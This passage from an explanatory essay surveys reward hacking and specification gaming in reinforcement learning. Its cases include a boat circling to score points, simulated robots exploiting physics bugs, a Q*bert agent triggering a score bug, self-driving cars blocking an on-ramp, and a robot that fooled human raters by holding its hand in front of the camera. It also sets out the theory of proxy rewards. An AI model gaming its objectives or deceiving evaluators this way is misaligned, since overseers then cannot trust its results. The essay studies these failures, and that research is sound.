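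The objection is correct about free energy. A real floor doesn't give back more energy than a foot puts in, so a robot that learned to vibrate like Cheney's would either fail to move or shake itself to pieces. The engineers would lose some time and perhaps a robot, but they would discover the problem quickly.

It is weaker for tasks that involve software, because the faulty program is part of the real world. An agent that finds a bug in a computer network can use it in the same network later. A machine can also break a designer's assumption without faulty physics. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell showed this in 2002 with an evolutionary algorithm that wired up real transistors, as Dharna and colleagues recount. They wanted an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave, at 25,000 cycles per second. They deliberately left out capacitors, the components that would normally set the frequency.

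The algorithm soon produced a circuit with a near-perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency was fluctuating rapidly. The circuit had become a radio instead of an oscillator. It picked up signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory, using the tracks on the circuit board as an antenna, and amplified them. The fitness function rewarded any output that looked steady over 2 milliseconds, only 50 cycles at the target frequency, and some of the radio signals were steady for that long.

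The laws of physics held. Bird and Layzell had assumed that any steady signal would come from the circuit, and they measured the signal without checking its source. The circuit would presumably have stopped working in a room without computers. The case supports Krakovna and colleagues' reply, although one circuit doesn't show how often this happens outside simulations. Engineers can also test a physical device in a way they can't test a simulated one, by moving it somewhere else and seeing whether it still works.

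### Guarding robot training in 2025 and 2026

Engineers could avoid simulator bugs by training on real robots, but this is slow and dangerous. A two-legged robot typically needs tens of millions of interactions to learn a stable gait, according to *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025). On hardware, that would take months of continuous operation, with many falls. Nearly all current research on robot walking therefore begins in simulation.

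Most of the errors that cause trouble now are less spectacular than those in Sims's simulator. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) lists inaccurate motor models, communication delays and inaccurate ground contact. A policy can exploit such an error without doing so deliberately or visibly. If a simulated motor responds a little too fast, for example, training will favour movements that need a fast motor.

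The paper's remedy is to disturb the forces at the simulated joints. Many teams also vary properties such as friction from one trial to the next. Both methods should work well against an exploit that depends on a precise coincidence, such as two corners touching at a particular angle, because the exploit no longer works reliably. They should help less with an error that all the variations share. For example, if every version of a simulator let agents push themselves along in mid-air, seekers would learn to surf in all of them.

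Another approach is to correct the simulator and compare it with the machine. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Parallel-Link Leg Mechanisms via Simulator-Side Dynamics Normalization* (2026) does this for a four-legged robot, comparing the force under one foot in simulation and on hardware while the robot rocks in place. It kept the rewards, training method and variation in ground contact the same for every simulator, so that differences would reflect how each one modelled the legs. Measuring force at the foot is useful because a contact exploit of the kind Cheney found would appear there as a push that the real floor doesn't supply. The final test is whether a policy works on the robot itself. In *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026) found that some policies did so on a four-legged Unitree Go1 without further training.

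Some simulators replace hand-written physics with a neural network that learns from recorded data to predict what happens next, and an agent trains inside those predictions. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber tried this in 2018 with the video game Doom, in which the player must dodge fireballs. Dharna and colleagues report that the agent learned to move in a way that, in some games, stopped the simulated monsters from ever shooting. When a fireball did begin to form, the agent extinguished it by moving in a particular way, which is impossible in Doom itself. The agent had found situations unlike those in the network's training data, where the network's errors helped the agent.

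*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) found that a learned simulator's prediction accuracy was a poor guide to whether it would produce working policies for a four-legged robot called ANYmal D. The researchers trained policies in various learned simulators, then tested them in a separate physics model they had built by hand in MuJoCo. Policies from a previously released simulator and from lightly modified copies of it could walk, but every simulator the researchers trained from scratch produced policies that fell over or stood still.

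In a comparison of 19 simulators, some of those that predicted motion more accurately one and eight steps ahead produced worse policies. The planned statistical tests were inconclusive, and a policy can fall over without having exploited a simulator error. But the result is consistent with what happened with Sims's swimmers, whose simulator was also accurate for ordinary motion. A policy in training also tries unusual motions, so a simulator with a low average error on recorded walking can still be badly wrong about the motions the policy finds.

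Running an existing walking policy inside each simulator did rank the simulators by walking. This was a secondary finding, but the check takes little effort and makes sense, because a simulator in which a good walker falls over is a poor place to learn to walk. It requires a policy that already works, which a team with a new kind of robot may not have.

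## Simulated runners that moved on their backs or with flailing arms

A simulated robot can move absurdly even when the physics is sound and the objective looks reasonable. HalfCheetah, a standard test in reinforcement learning, is a flat robot with two legs that moves in a vertical plane, so it can run forwards or backwards but can't turn. According to Gymnasium's *Half Cheetah*, the page that documents the test, a policy controls the torque at six joints and receives this reward at each step:

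$$r = v_x - 0.1\sum_{i=1}^{6} a_i^2$$

Here $v_x$ is the forward speed in metres per second, and each $a_i$ is a torque signal between −1 and 1. Full effort at all six joints subtracts only 0.6 from the reward, so even then the reward is positive once the robot moves faster than 0.6 metres per second. The policy's inputs include the angle of the body, but the reward doesn't depend on it. Each attempt lasts 1,000 steps, or 50 seconds, even if the robot falls over at the start.

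### How a half-cheetah may have ended up on its back

Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, describes a run in which HalfCheetah learned to travel forwards while lying on its back. He offers this sequence as his best guess at what happened:

1. While the robot was moving at random, falling forwards earned more than standing still.
2. Training reinforced the fall until the robot did it consistently.
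3. From there, a single large burst of force produced a backflip, which earned a little more.
4. The robot tried the backflip often enough that it became a habit too.
5. Once the robot regularly landed on its back, learning to move forwards from there was easier than learning to get up and run.

If the guess is right, each change improved the score, while getting up again would have lowered it for a while. Irpan adds that we can call the result dumb only because we see the robot from outside and already know that running on your feet is better, whereas the learner has only a list of numbers and a reward.

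Irpan reserves the term "reward hacking" for clever solutions that earn more reward than the one the designer intended. He calls the HalfCheetah run a poor local optimum, a kind of failure he considers much more common, and blames it on too little exploration before the runner settled into that movement. Retraining from different random movements may well produce a normal runner under the same reward, but it would not reliably have stopped DeepMind's arm from flipping the brick, because the flip earned the reward the arm was trained to maximize.

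Another repair is to end the attempt when the robot falls, as many walking tasks do. *DeepMimic* (Peng, Abbeel and colleagues, 2018) gives two reasons: a fallen character earns nothing for the rest of the attempt, and training doesn't fill up with examples of characters struggling on the ground. With HalfCheetah, this rule would have removed any benefit from learning to move upside down. But ending attempts early can backfire. One of Irpan's colleagues trained an agent to navigate a room and ended the attempt, without a penalty, if it left the permitted area. Penalties inside were frequent and rewards hard to reach, so the agent learned to leave as soon as possible.

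### Obstacle courses and flailing arms

In *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (2017), Heess, TB and colleagues at DeepMind tried to get good movement by varying the environment and keeping the reward simple. They reasoned that a peculiar gait might work on flat ground but fail at a hurdle, so varied terrain should favour more robust gaits. They trained a two-dimensional two-legged walker, a four-legged body and a humanoid on courses with hurdles, gaps, ramps, walls and platforms, generating a new course for each attempt.

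The humanoid's reward was

$$r = \min(v_x, 4) - 0.005(v_x^2 + v_y^2) - 0.05y^2 - 0.02\lVert u\rVert^2 + 0.02$$

where $v_x$ and $v_y$ are its forward and sideways speeds, $y$ is its distance from the centre of the track, and $u$ contains the signals to its joints. The last term rewards it for each step without a fall. The speed limit of 4 metres per second was the usual setting.

The method worked well for the simpler bodies. The walker learned to crouch under platforms and jump hurdles nearly as tall as itself, although the reward had no term for crouching or jumping. The four-legged body learned which obstacles to climb and which to walk around. Policies learned faster when the hurdles got gradually taller along the course, and training on hurdles also tended to help with slopes, rough surfaces and changes in friction.

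The humanoid learned to cross its courses too, but often with what Heess and colleagues call "entertaining but visually unsatisfactory gaits". In the accompanying video, its arms flailed. In *Training in Task Space to Speed Up and Guide Reinforcement Learning*, Bellegarda and Byl describe this as probably a local optimum. Their own simulated robot, which had four limbs and skated on wheels, typically waved one rear limb in the air and skated on the other three. When their policy set positions for the wheels instead of angles for the 28 joints, the robot earned much more reward with far less training, so waving a limb was clearly not the best way to skate.

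The flailing arms are harder to classify. Heess and colleagues repeated their training with different random starting values and got very different gaits. Some of the odd gaits scored lower than the more natural ones, which suggests a local optimum, but others scored just as well. More training wouldn't fix those, because a more natural gait would earn no more reward.

By a rough calculation, arm movements have little effect on the score. Suppose the joint signals range from −1 to 1, as in HalfCheetah, and six of them move the arms. Driving all six at full strength then lowers the score by 0.12 per step. For a humanoid running at 3 metres per second, this still raises the total score if it adds just over 0.12 metres per second or prevents an occasional fall. At a tenth of full strength the penalty is 0.0012, which is probably too small to affect training. People control their arms for reasons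 the formula leaves out, such as tired shoulders, nearby runners and embarrassment.

### Starting positions, survival bonuses and joint control

Choices that seem unrelated to style also affect how a simulated body moves. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) varied these choices one at a time in standard walking tasks, usually with ten training runs per setting.

A flat walker trained from almost identical starting positions scored 2,459 on average, but only 644 when it was tested from joint angles drawn from 30% of their full range. Walkers trained on this wider range scored 2,359. The starting position made little difference to HalfCheetah, perhaps because it is stable after a fall and soon reaches a similar position from almost anywhere. Wider ranges also made most of the tasks harder to learn.

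The survival bonus, a reward for each time step without a fall, had a more visible effect. With no bonus, the walker learned to fall forwards. With a bonus of 1 it walked, and with a bonus of 5 it balanced in place. Over 1,000 time steps, standing still collects 5,000 points from the larger bonus, while a walker that tries to move and falls after 50 time steps collects only 250. Steady walking would score highest, since it earns the full bonus plus a reward for speed, but early attempts forfeit too much of the bonus for the learner to reach that point.

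Reda and colleagues found a similar trap in how policies control joints. Some policies choose torques, while others choose target angles and leave a simple controller to work out the torques. A policy that chooses target angles can stand by always outputting the same angles, and it collects the survival bonus for doing so. Training the walker first from more varied positions helped it avoid this.

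Reda and colleagues also cite a thesis by Farzad Abdolhosseini on the maximum torque of the joints. Bodies with strong joints earned more reward, while those with joints below a certain strength never learned to walk. But strong joints also make unnatural movement easier, so the team suggests starting with strong joints and weakening them during training. All these results come from fairly simple bodies, and the team's own experiments used only one learning algorithm, so the best settings will differ for other bodies and algorithms.

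### Charging for effort

Animals have to find the energy they spend on moving, so charging a robot for effort is a natural way to discourage flailing. Peng and colleagues thought that such penalties often bring only modest improvements. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, got more out of them with a four-legged Unitree A1. Their reward was

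$$r = 20v^* - 20\,|v_x - v^*| - v_y^2 - \omega^2 - 0.04\,P$$

where $v^*$ is the target speed, $\omega$ is the rate of turning and $P$ is the mechanical power at the joints. The first term is a survival bonus. A robot that stands still earns about zero, because the bonus cancels the penalty for missing the target speed. At a target of 0.375 metres per second, a robot that walks straight at the right speed earns 7.5 minus the charge for energy.

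The robot walked at 0.375 metres per second, trotted at 0.9 and bounced at 1.5, much as a sheep or horse changes gait with speed. In simulation, its walk used about a third as much energy per metre as a conventional controller with a preset sequence of steps. Without the penalty for energy use, the simulated robot tapped its feet on the ground at high frequency.

The energy penalty was not enough by itself. On perfectly flat ground, all ten training runs ended in tilted, unstable gaits. Slightly uneven ground fixed this and made the robot lift its feet higher, which supports Heess and colleagues' idea about varied terrain. The robot also learned to stand still before it learned to walk, which makes sense because clumsy movement can get a negative reward. A large enough energy penalty could keep the robot standing still.

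In *Learning Symmetric and Low-Energy Locomotion*, Yu, Turk and Liu (2018) used simulated forces to help the character balance and move forwards through the difficult early stage, and the amount of help changed as it learned. They also added a training term that favoured symmetrical movement. The resulting gaits were much closer to a person's, even though the character had no recordings to copy.

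It is still hard to choose how large an energy penalty should be. *ECO* (2026) notes that designers often keep these penalties small to avoid disrupting the main task, so they do little to reduce excessive torque. It treats energy as a constraint instead of a term to weigh against speed. A penalty can also discourage useful effort. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) notes that a humanoid's joints must absorb energy to steady its torso, and that a penalty on all power treats absorbing energy the same as adding it. Its own penalty applies only when the motors add energy.

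### Copying recorded movement

Instead of working out which penalties produce natural running, a designer can show the learner an example. Peng and colleagues rewarded simulated characters for matching a recording of a person, or an animator's drawing if no recording existed. Four measurements went into the imitation reward, with weights of 0.65 for the angles of the joints, 0.15 for the positions of the hands and feet, 0.1 for the speeds of the joints and 0.1 for the position of the centre of mass. The angle reward was

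$$r_{\text{pose}} = \exp\Big(-2\sum_j d_j^2\Big)$$

where $d_j$ is the difference at joint $j$ in radians. If both shoulders are 1 radian (57 degrees) away from the recording and everything else matches, this falls from 1 to 0.018. Flailing arms therefore cost almost all of the largest part of the reward, whereas under Heess and colleagues' formula they cost next to nothing.

To teach acrobatics, Peng and colleagues also started attempts at random moments in the recording, including in mid-air, so that the character could practise landing before it could jump. A character that has to start a backflip from the ground will fail many times before it discovers that completing one is rewarded. With these random starts, their humanoid learned cartwheels, spin kicks and flips.

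Imitation is limited because a recording shows how a body moved, but not the forces involved or what would suit a different body. Fu and colleagues note that copied gaits can look realistic without being efficient for a particular robot. *Learning to Walk in Costume* (2025) describes a humanoid trained with a related method, in which a second network learns to tell the robot's movements from recorded ones, and the robot earns reward for making them hard to tell apart. The robot still needed additional rewards for lifting its feet and not stumbling. Without either reward, it took faster steps with spikes of impact force that could have damaged it.

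### Asking people which clip is better

People can often recognise a good movement that they could neither perform nor define. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this ability to train a reward function. A person watches two clips, each one or two seconds long, and chooses the better one. A neural network, the reward model, assigns a reward to each moment. If the totals for the two clips are $R_1$ and $R_2$, the model's probability that the person will prefer the first is

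$$P = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

The reward model predicts a 50% chance that a person will prefer the first clip if both clips have the same total reward, and an 88% chance if the first clip's total is 2 higher. Training adjusts the model to fit the choices people have made, while reinforcement learning trains the policy on the model's rewards. People then compare new clips from the policy as it improves.

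People's comparisons of clips taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, using 900 comparisons in less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, and the result was much less elegant. With 800 comparisons, a simulated robot called HalfCheetah learned to move forwards on one leg. On Ant, a task with a four-legged robot, people's comparisons also worked better than comparisons based on the original reward, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright.

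Christiano and colleagues removed the rule that ended an attempt after a fall, because it would have given the learner information about the task even without a reward. They replaced it with a penalty that the learner had to discover.

A reward model can be wrong about behaviour that nobody has judged. When the team collected all its comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same rally endlessly. The early clips showed poor play, so the reward model presumably learned little from them about what a competent player should do. Collecting comparisons throughout training reduces this problem.

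Human feedback doesn't help when the person misjudges the clip. One robot that was meant to grasp an object learned instead to hold its hand between the object and the camera. It succeeded if a person approved a flat video, in which a hand in front of an object looks much like a hand around it. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth. But people watching a clip still can't see how much force a joint is using or how hot a motor is getting, so a gait they approve of could still wreck a robot.

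### Reward functions written by language models

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they designed reward functions by trial and error, and 89% said their own rewards were less than optimal. The team instead gave GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, the simulation's code and a description of the task, and had it write 16 candidate reward functions. They trained a policy on each, and GPT-4 revised the best candidate using a report on how each part of its reward had changed during training. Five separate searches of five rounds each produced 400 candidates per task.

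The resulting rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 tasks, but people had written the measure used to pick the best candidate. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about running, yet a search that keeps only the highest-scoring candidate can discard what they learned if the measure leaves it out.

An experiment with a running humanoid suggests that this happened. Ma and colleagues replaced the automatic report with written comments from a person who watched the humanoid and said what should change. They then showed videos to 20 people outside the project, and a large majority preferred the humanoid trained with the comments, which ran a little slower but had a safer and more stable gait. In *ROSETTA*, Srivastava, Wang and colleagues extend this use of language by building reward code from people's unrestricted comments.

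*LAPP* (2025) uses a language model to make the comparisons that people made for Christiano and colleagues. Its four-legged robot learned a backflip that earlier rewards, whether from people or models, had failed to produce. This method greatly reduces the human work needed for feedback. But the language model's comparisons can also be wrong, and a policy trained on them can exploit the errors just as it can with human feedback.

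### Moving the gaits to real robots

A strange gait is mostly funny in simulation, where motors don't overheat and falls do no damage. Fu and colleagues warn that the rapid tapping they saw without an energy penalty can burn out a real robot's motors and doesn't transfer to hardware. The penalty therefore made the gait more practical as well as more natural.

To move their good gaits to the A1, Fu and colleagues first trained a policy in simulation, using facts that a real robot can't measure directly, such as friction, motor strength and the weight of its load. A second network learned to estimate these facts from the robot's recent movements, and its estimates replaced the true values on the real robot. The robot averaged 0.396 metres per second at a target of 0.375, and 0.914 at a target of 0.9. The bounce was less accurate, at 1.714 for a target of 1.5. The robot also walked and trotted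 with a kilogram of water strapped to its back, twice the heaviest load in its training. The researchers didn't try this with the bounce because the extra weight would have stopped the operator from quickly lifting the robot to safety.

In 2018, Irpan pointed out that Boston Dynamics, the company most people associated with robots, mostly used classical control methods instead of reinforcement learning. Humanoid research in 2025 and 2026 relies heavily on reinforcement learning, often combined with recorded human movement, and its reward functions are much longer than the one Heess and colleagues used.

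*Learning Versatile Humanoid Manipulation with Touch Dreaming*, a 2026 paper on humanoids that handle objects, for example, rewards a robot for following the commanded speed and keeping its torso at the right angle. Penalties discourage energy use, abrupt changes in action, sliding feet, stumbling and unwanted contacts. Another reward encourages steps by counting how long the feet stay in their current phase, on the ground or in the air. It applies only when exactly one foot is on the ground, which excludes hopping, and only when the robot has a command to move, so that it doesn't march on the spot. The count stops at 0.4 seconds, presumably to keep the robot from balancing on one leg.

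*Architecture Is All You Need* (2025) specifies the rhythm more directly. Each foot has a clock and should touch the ground during the first 55% of its cycle. The robot earns a point for each foot that matches its clock. When the commanded speed is almost zero, the robot earns these points for keeping both feet on the ground, so it also learns to stand from the same reward.

The designer can choose the style by changing the reward weights. In *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a reward for matching the knees has a weight of 3 for walking and 25 for goose-stepping. Jumping needs a penalty during the standing phase because the robot could otherwise collect reward for small, pointless hops. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance* penalizes a humanoid that keeps jumping with both feet off the ground when it should be learning to walk.

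## The racing boat that scored points without finishing the race

Video games already keep score, so a designer seemingly doesn't have to write a reward. In 2016 OpenAI used the score of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, to train a reinforcement learning agent. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that players score by hitting targets laid out along the route, and that the game doesn't directly reward progress around the course. Most people, however, take the goal to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats.

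The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its circles to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored 20% higher, on average, than human players.

OpenAI had put the game into an internal benchmark for racing because it assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing. The assumption was probably sound for human players, because someone trying to win follows the course and hits targets along the way, so a high score usually goes with a good race. People also know what a race is. A player who discovered the lagoon would see that circling in it meant giving up on the race, so the score didn't need to penalise circling when only people were playing.

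### When circling beats finishing

Most reinforcement learning algorithms value a reward less the further away it is. They multiply a reward $t$ steps in the future by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. To take an invented example, suppose a boat is 20 steps from the finish, which pays 100 points and ends the game. The boat can instead circle forever and collect 1 point per step. The two plans are worth

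$$V_{\text{finish}} = 100\gamma^{20}, \qquad V_{\text{circle}} = \gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \dots = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

| Discount factor | Value of finishing | Value of circling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 12.2 | 9 |
| 0.95 | 35.8 | 19 |
| 0.99 | 81.8 | 99 |
| 0.999 | 98.0 | 999 |

Finishing is the better plan only when $\gamma$ is between about 0.876 and 0.987. Below that range, the finish is too distant to matter much, so the boat takes nearby points instead. Above it, the endless small rewards add up to more than the reward for finishing.

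Raising the prize helps, but a higher discount factor requires a larger prize. The prize must exceed 121 points at 0.99 and about 1,019 at 0.999. Without discounting, no prize is large enough unless the game has a time limit. In CoastRunners, the circling agent had the higher score even before discounting, so OpenAI couldn't have fixed the problem by raising the discount factor.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned the race into a small test. The track is a ring of eight squares around a wall, and every second square has an arrow pointing clockwise. Under the rules in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), a boat gains 3 points each time it enters an arrow square in the clockwise direction and loses 1 point for every step, over 20 steps. A boat that races around the track therefore alternates between a net gain of 2 points and a loss of 1, for a total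 of 10. A boat that repeatedly steps onto the first arrow square and back receives the same sequence of rewards.

The reward thus gives a learner no reason to race, and both learning algorithms in *AI Safety Gridworlds* learned to move back and forth. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) trained ten agents on a score that instead rewards each clockwise move and penalises each counter-clockwise one, and all ten circled the track.

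### Hints that cancel around a loop

*Reward shaping* means adding small rewards along the way to a goal, like those DeepMind's arm received for reaching and grasping a brick. Krakovna and colleagues also consider the boat's targets a form of reward shaping.

Researchers knew well before CoastRunners that shaping could send a learner in circles. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) cites a 1998 experiment in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away. The agent rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

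A year later, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add hints without changing which policy is best. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which might be higher for states closer to the goal. When the learner moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives the extra reward

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

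Without discounting, $\gamma$ is 1 and the extra reward is simply the change in potential. If a learner travels from A to B to C and back to A, its extra rewards add up to

$$[\Phi(B) - \Phi(A)] + [\Phi(C) - \Phi(B)] + [\Phi(A) - \Phi(C)] = 0$$

Each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the learner loses on the way back whatever it gained on the way out. This is true of a loop of any length.

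With discounting, the sum no longer cancels exactly around a loop, but most of it still cancels along any path. After $n$ steps from a starting state $s_0$, the discounted extra rewards total

$$\gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The first term shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, and the second depends only on where the learner started. Every policy's total therefore changes by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. Without discounting, the theorem also requires that every policy eventually reaches a final state.

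Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any other change to the reward, except multiplying all rewards by a positive number, can make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment.

Klassen works through a small version of the bicycle example. Each move loses 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. If the designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal, a move forwards and back again earns 2 − 1 = 1 point, so without discounting the cyclist earns more by going back and forth forever than by arriving. If the 3 points instead come from a potential that rises by 3 at each place along the road, a move back loses an additional 3 points, and the round trip earns 2 − 4 = −2, the same as before the designer added any points.

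Each circle earned the boat points and returned it to the same position with the same targets standing, so its rewards can't come from a potential. A designer could define a potential that counts the targets currently knocked over, but the boat would then lose points each time a target reappeared.

But replacing the targets with a potential would not have been enough to make the boat race. The theorem shows that adding a potential does not change the best policy under the original reward, so that reward must already favour finishing. OpenAI would have needed to reward finishing, and could then have added a potential that rises along the course. *Reward Signal Design for Autonomous Racing* (2021) gives some evidence that rewarding progress helps. On a track with random obstacles, agents rewarded for distance along a line took about 10 seconds per lap and completed at least 98% of their laps,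 while an agent without a racing reward took 11.1 seconds per lap. The fastest agent, which had a different reward, took 8.8 seconds but completed only 94.3% of its laps.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a learner will find the best policy. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several common algorithms, adding a potential has the same effect as starting the learner with different estimates of how good each action is. A learner can correct a bad starting estimate through experience, whereas the targets in the lagoon kept giving points. But a misleading potential can waste a lot of training time. According to Klassen, learning would be easy if the potential of each state equalled the most reward a learner could expect from there, but a designer who knew that would have nearly solved the task.

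### Two ways to score at Q\*bert

In the Atari game Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colours while avoiding enemies, and completes a level when every cube has changed. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used a simple evolutionary algorithm to train neural networks to play it. In each round they tested 798 random variations on the current network and combined the best 50 into the next one.

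One agent collected some points at the start and then stopped trying to complete the level. It waited until an enemy was next to it, then jumped off the pyramid, and the enemy followed. The agent lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for an extra life, so it could repeat this indefinitely. The trick worked only because the researchers had let each attempt continue after a death, so that agents could learn strategies spanning several lives.

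Another agent, playing Q\*bert, completed the first level and then hopped about seemingly at random. The cubes started to blink, the game didn't advance to the second level, and the score rose to nearly 1 million. Chrabaszcz and colleagues didn't know why. Warren Davis, who worked on the arcade original, told the BBC that it "certainly doesn't look right", though he didn't know the code of the version they used (*AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game*).

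The agent triggered this bug in only 8 of 30 test games, so its average of 263,242 points poorly represents a typical game. Agents from two other training runs with the same settings averaged 16,673 and 5,137 points.

Irpan recommends Atari games as tests because the goal in each is to maximise the score, so nobody has to design a reward. Both Q\*bert agents succeeded by that standard, and Chrabaszcz and colleagues present the bug as an example of the novel solutions their algorithm can find. But the score was a very poor measure of skill at Q\*bert, since the agent with nearly a million points was stuck between the first level and the second.

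The same algorithm did something equally silly in the submarine game Seaquest, for a different reason. Its agents dived to the bottom and fired left and right until they ran out of oxygen, though any person would know that the crew needs air. Here the agents could have scored more by surfacing, since a submarine that survives can keep scoring. The researchers describe the behaviour as a local optimum that is easy to reach and hard to leave.

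### The objection that all this is obvious

Irpan was annoyed when OpenAI published its post about the boat, because he thought it was "blindingly obvious" that a learner with the wrong reward does strange things. He later conceded that the post was good, mainly because he couldn't find a more compelling video of the problem. That makes the boat a good teaching example, but it doesn't answer his objection that the point was obvious.

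The objection is right that, in general, an agent that gains points only by hitting targets will hit targets, and nobody at OpenAI would have denied it. But OpenAI had missed a fact about this particular game. To predict the result, someone would have had to notice that the targets reappear, that three of them are close enough together to hit in one circle, and that circling scores more points than finishing the race. Knowing that a bad reward leads to bad behaviour wouldn't have helped a designer who missed these details and believed the reward was good.

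Testing a reward shows a designer only how it works for the learner in the trial, because a stronger learner may find a loophole that a weaker one missed. Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt tested this in 2022 by writing proxy rewards, which stand in for the true reward, and training agents on them. Skalse, Howe and colleagues report in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that this led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

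Pan and his colleagues also varied how capable the agents were by changing the size of their networks, the precision of their actions, the noise in their observations and the length of their training. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In some settings, agents past a certain level of capability switched to a different kind of behaviour and their true reward dropped sharply, so a trial with a slightly weaker agent would have given no warning of the drop.

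The team wrote its proxies to study the problem, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often engineers get a reward wrong. Even so, the damage could be large. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) repeated three of the experiments and measured the true reward. They compared agents trained on each proxy with an ordinary "base" policy, such as a standard model of human driving, and with agents trained on the true reward. All the values are negative, and closer to zero is better.

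| Task | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |

Irpan's objection seems fair for the glucose task, where the proxy put the cost of insulin first and patients unsurprisingly suffered. The traffic task is better evidence against it. A few self-driving cars shared a road with human drivers, and the true reward was for short commutes. The proxy was average speed, which sounds reasonable because faster traffic means shorter commutes when people drive normally. The self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramp, so traffic already on the highway moved freely while everyone behind them waited.

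### Proxies that nobody can game

Skalse and colleagues investigated when a proxy can be simpler than the true reward but still safe to optimise. They call the two reward functions *hackable* if one policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable, and a policy change that raises the proxy reward can never lower the true reward.

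In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is 1 for each clean room. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning just the attic earns a higher proxy reward than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, but a lower true reward. That reversal makes the pair of rewards hackable. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible, as long as the robot either definitely cleans each room or definitely doesn't.

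That proxy fails once the robot can act at random. One policy always cleans only the attic and scores 1 on both rewards. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten. It scores 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the true reward, so the worse policy scores higher on the proxy.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens very generally. Their theorem applies to environments with finitely many states and actions, and to any set of policies that contains some policy and all policies with sufficiently similar action probabilities. Two rewards can be unhackable on such a set only if they rank all its policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same score. The set of all policies qualifies, and so does the set of all policies that come close to the best possible proxy score. Potential-based hints are safe because they don't change the ranking.

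The result is different for a finite list of policies, such as all those that always take the same action in the same state. Skalse and colleagues prove that every reward then has an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently but still rates some above others. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that this second theorem needs an extra condition. If each policy is plotted as a point according to how often it takes each action in each state, the points must not all lie on one line, which rules out only unusual cases.

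These theorems are less informative about practice than they may seem. Skalse and colleagues point out that a hackable proxy may never lead to hacking, and that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a pair of rewards as hackable even if the only reversal involves an elaborate behaviour that training would be unlikely to find, one that is excellent but scores badly on the proxy. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that we can't tell from the label whether the trained policy is harmful or beneficial. The CoastRunners score is hackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition, but so is almost any score that a sensible person would be happy to use.

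Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often optimising a proxy first helps and then hurts. They used small artificial environments and made each proxy by blending the true reward with a random one. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true reward rose and then fell as they optimised the proxy harder. The effect was milder for short-sighted agents, much as a somewhat lower discount factor makes the boat in the invented example finish its race. The percentage depends on how the team generated its rewards, so it may not carry over to rewards that people write. The experiment shows that the pattern can occur without a badly designed game.

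*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the theory from rewards to simulators. A simulator is exploitable if it ranks two policies in the opposite order from reality, as Sims's did when it scored twitching above swimming. The paper proves that exploitability is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large. Even for a finite list of policies, the conditions that guarantee a safe proxy reward don't guarantee a safe simulator.

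### Staying close to ordinary behaviour

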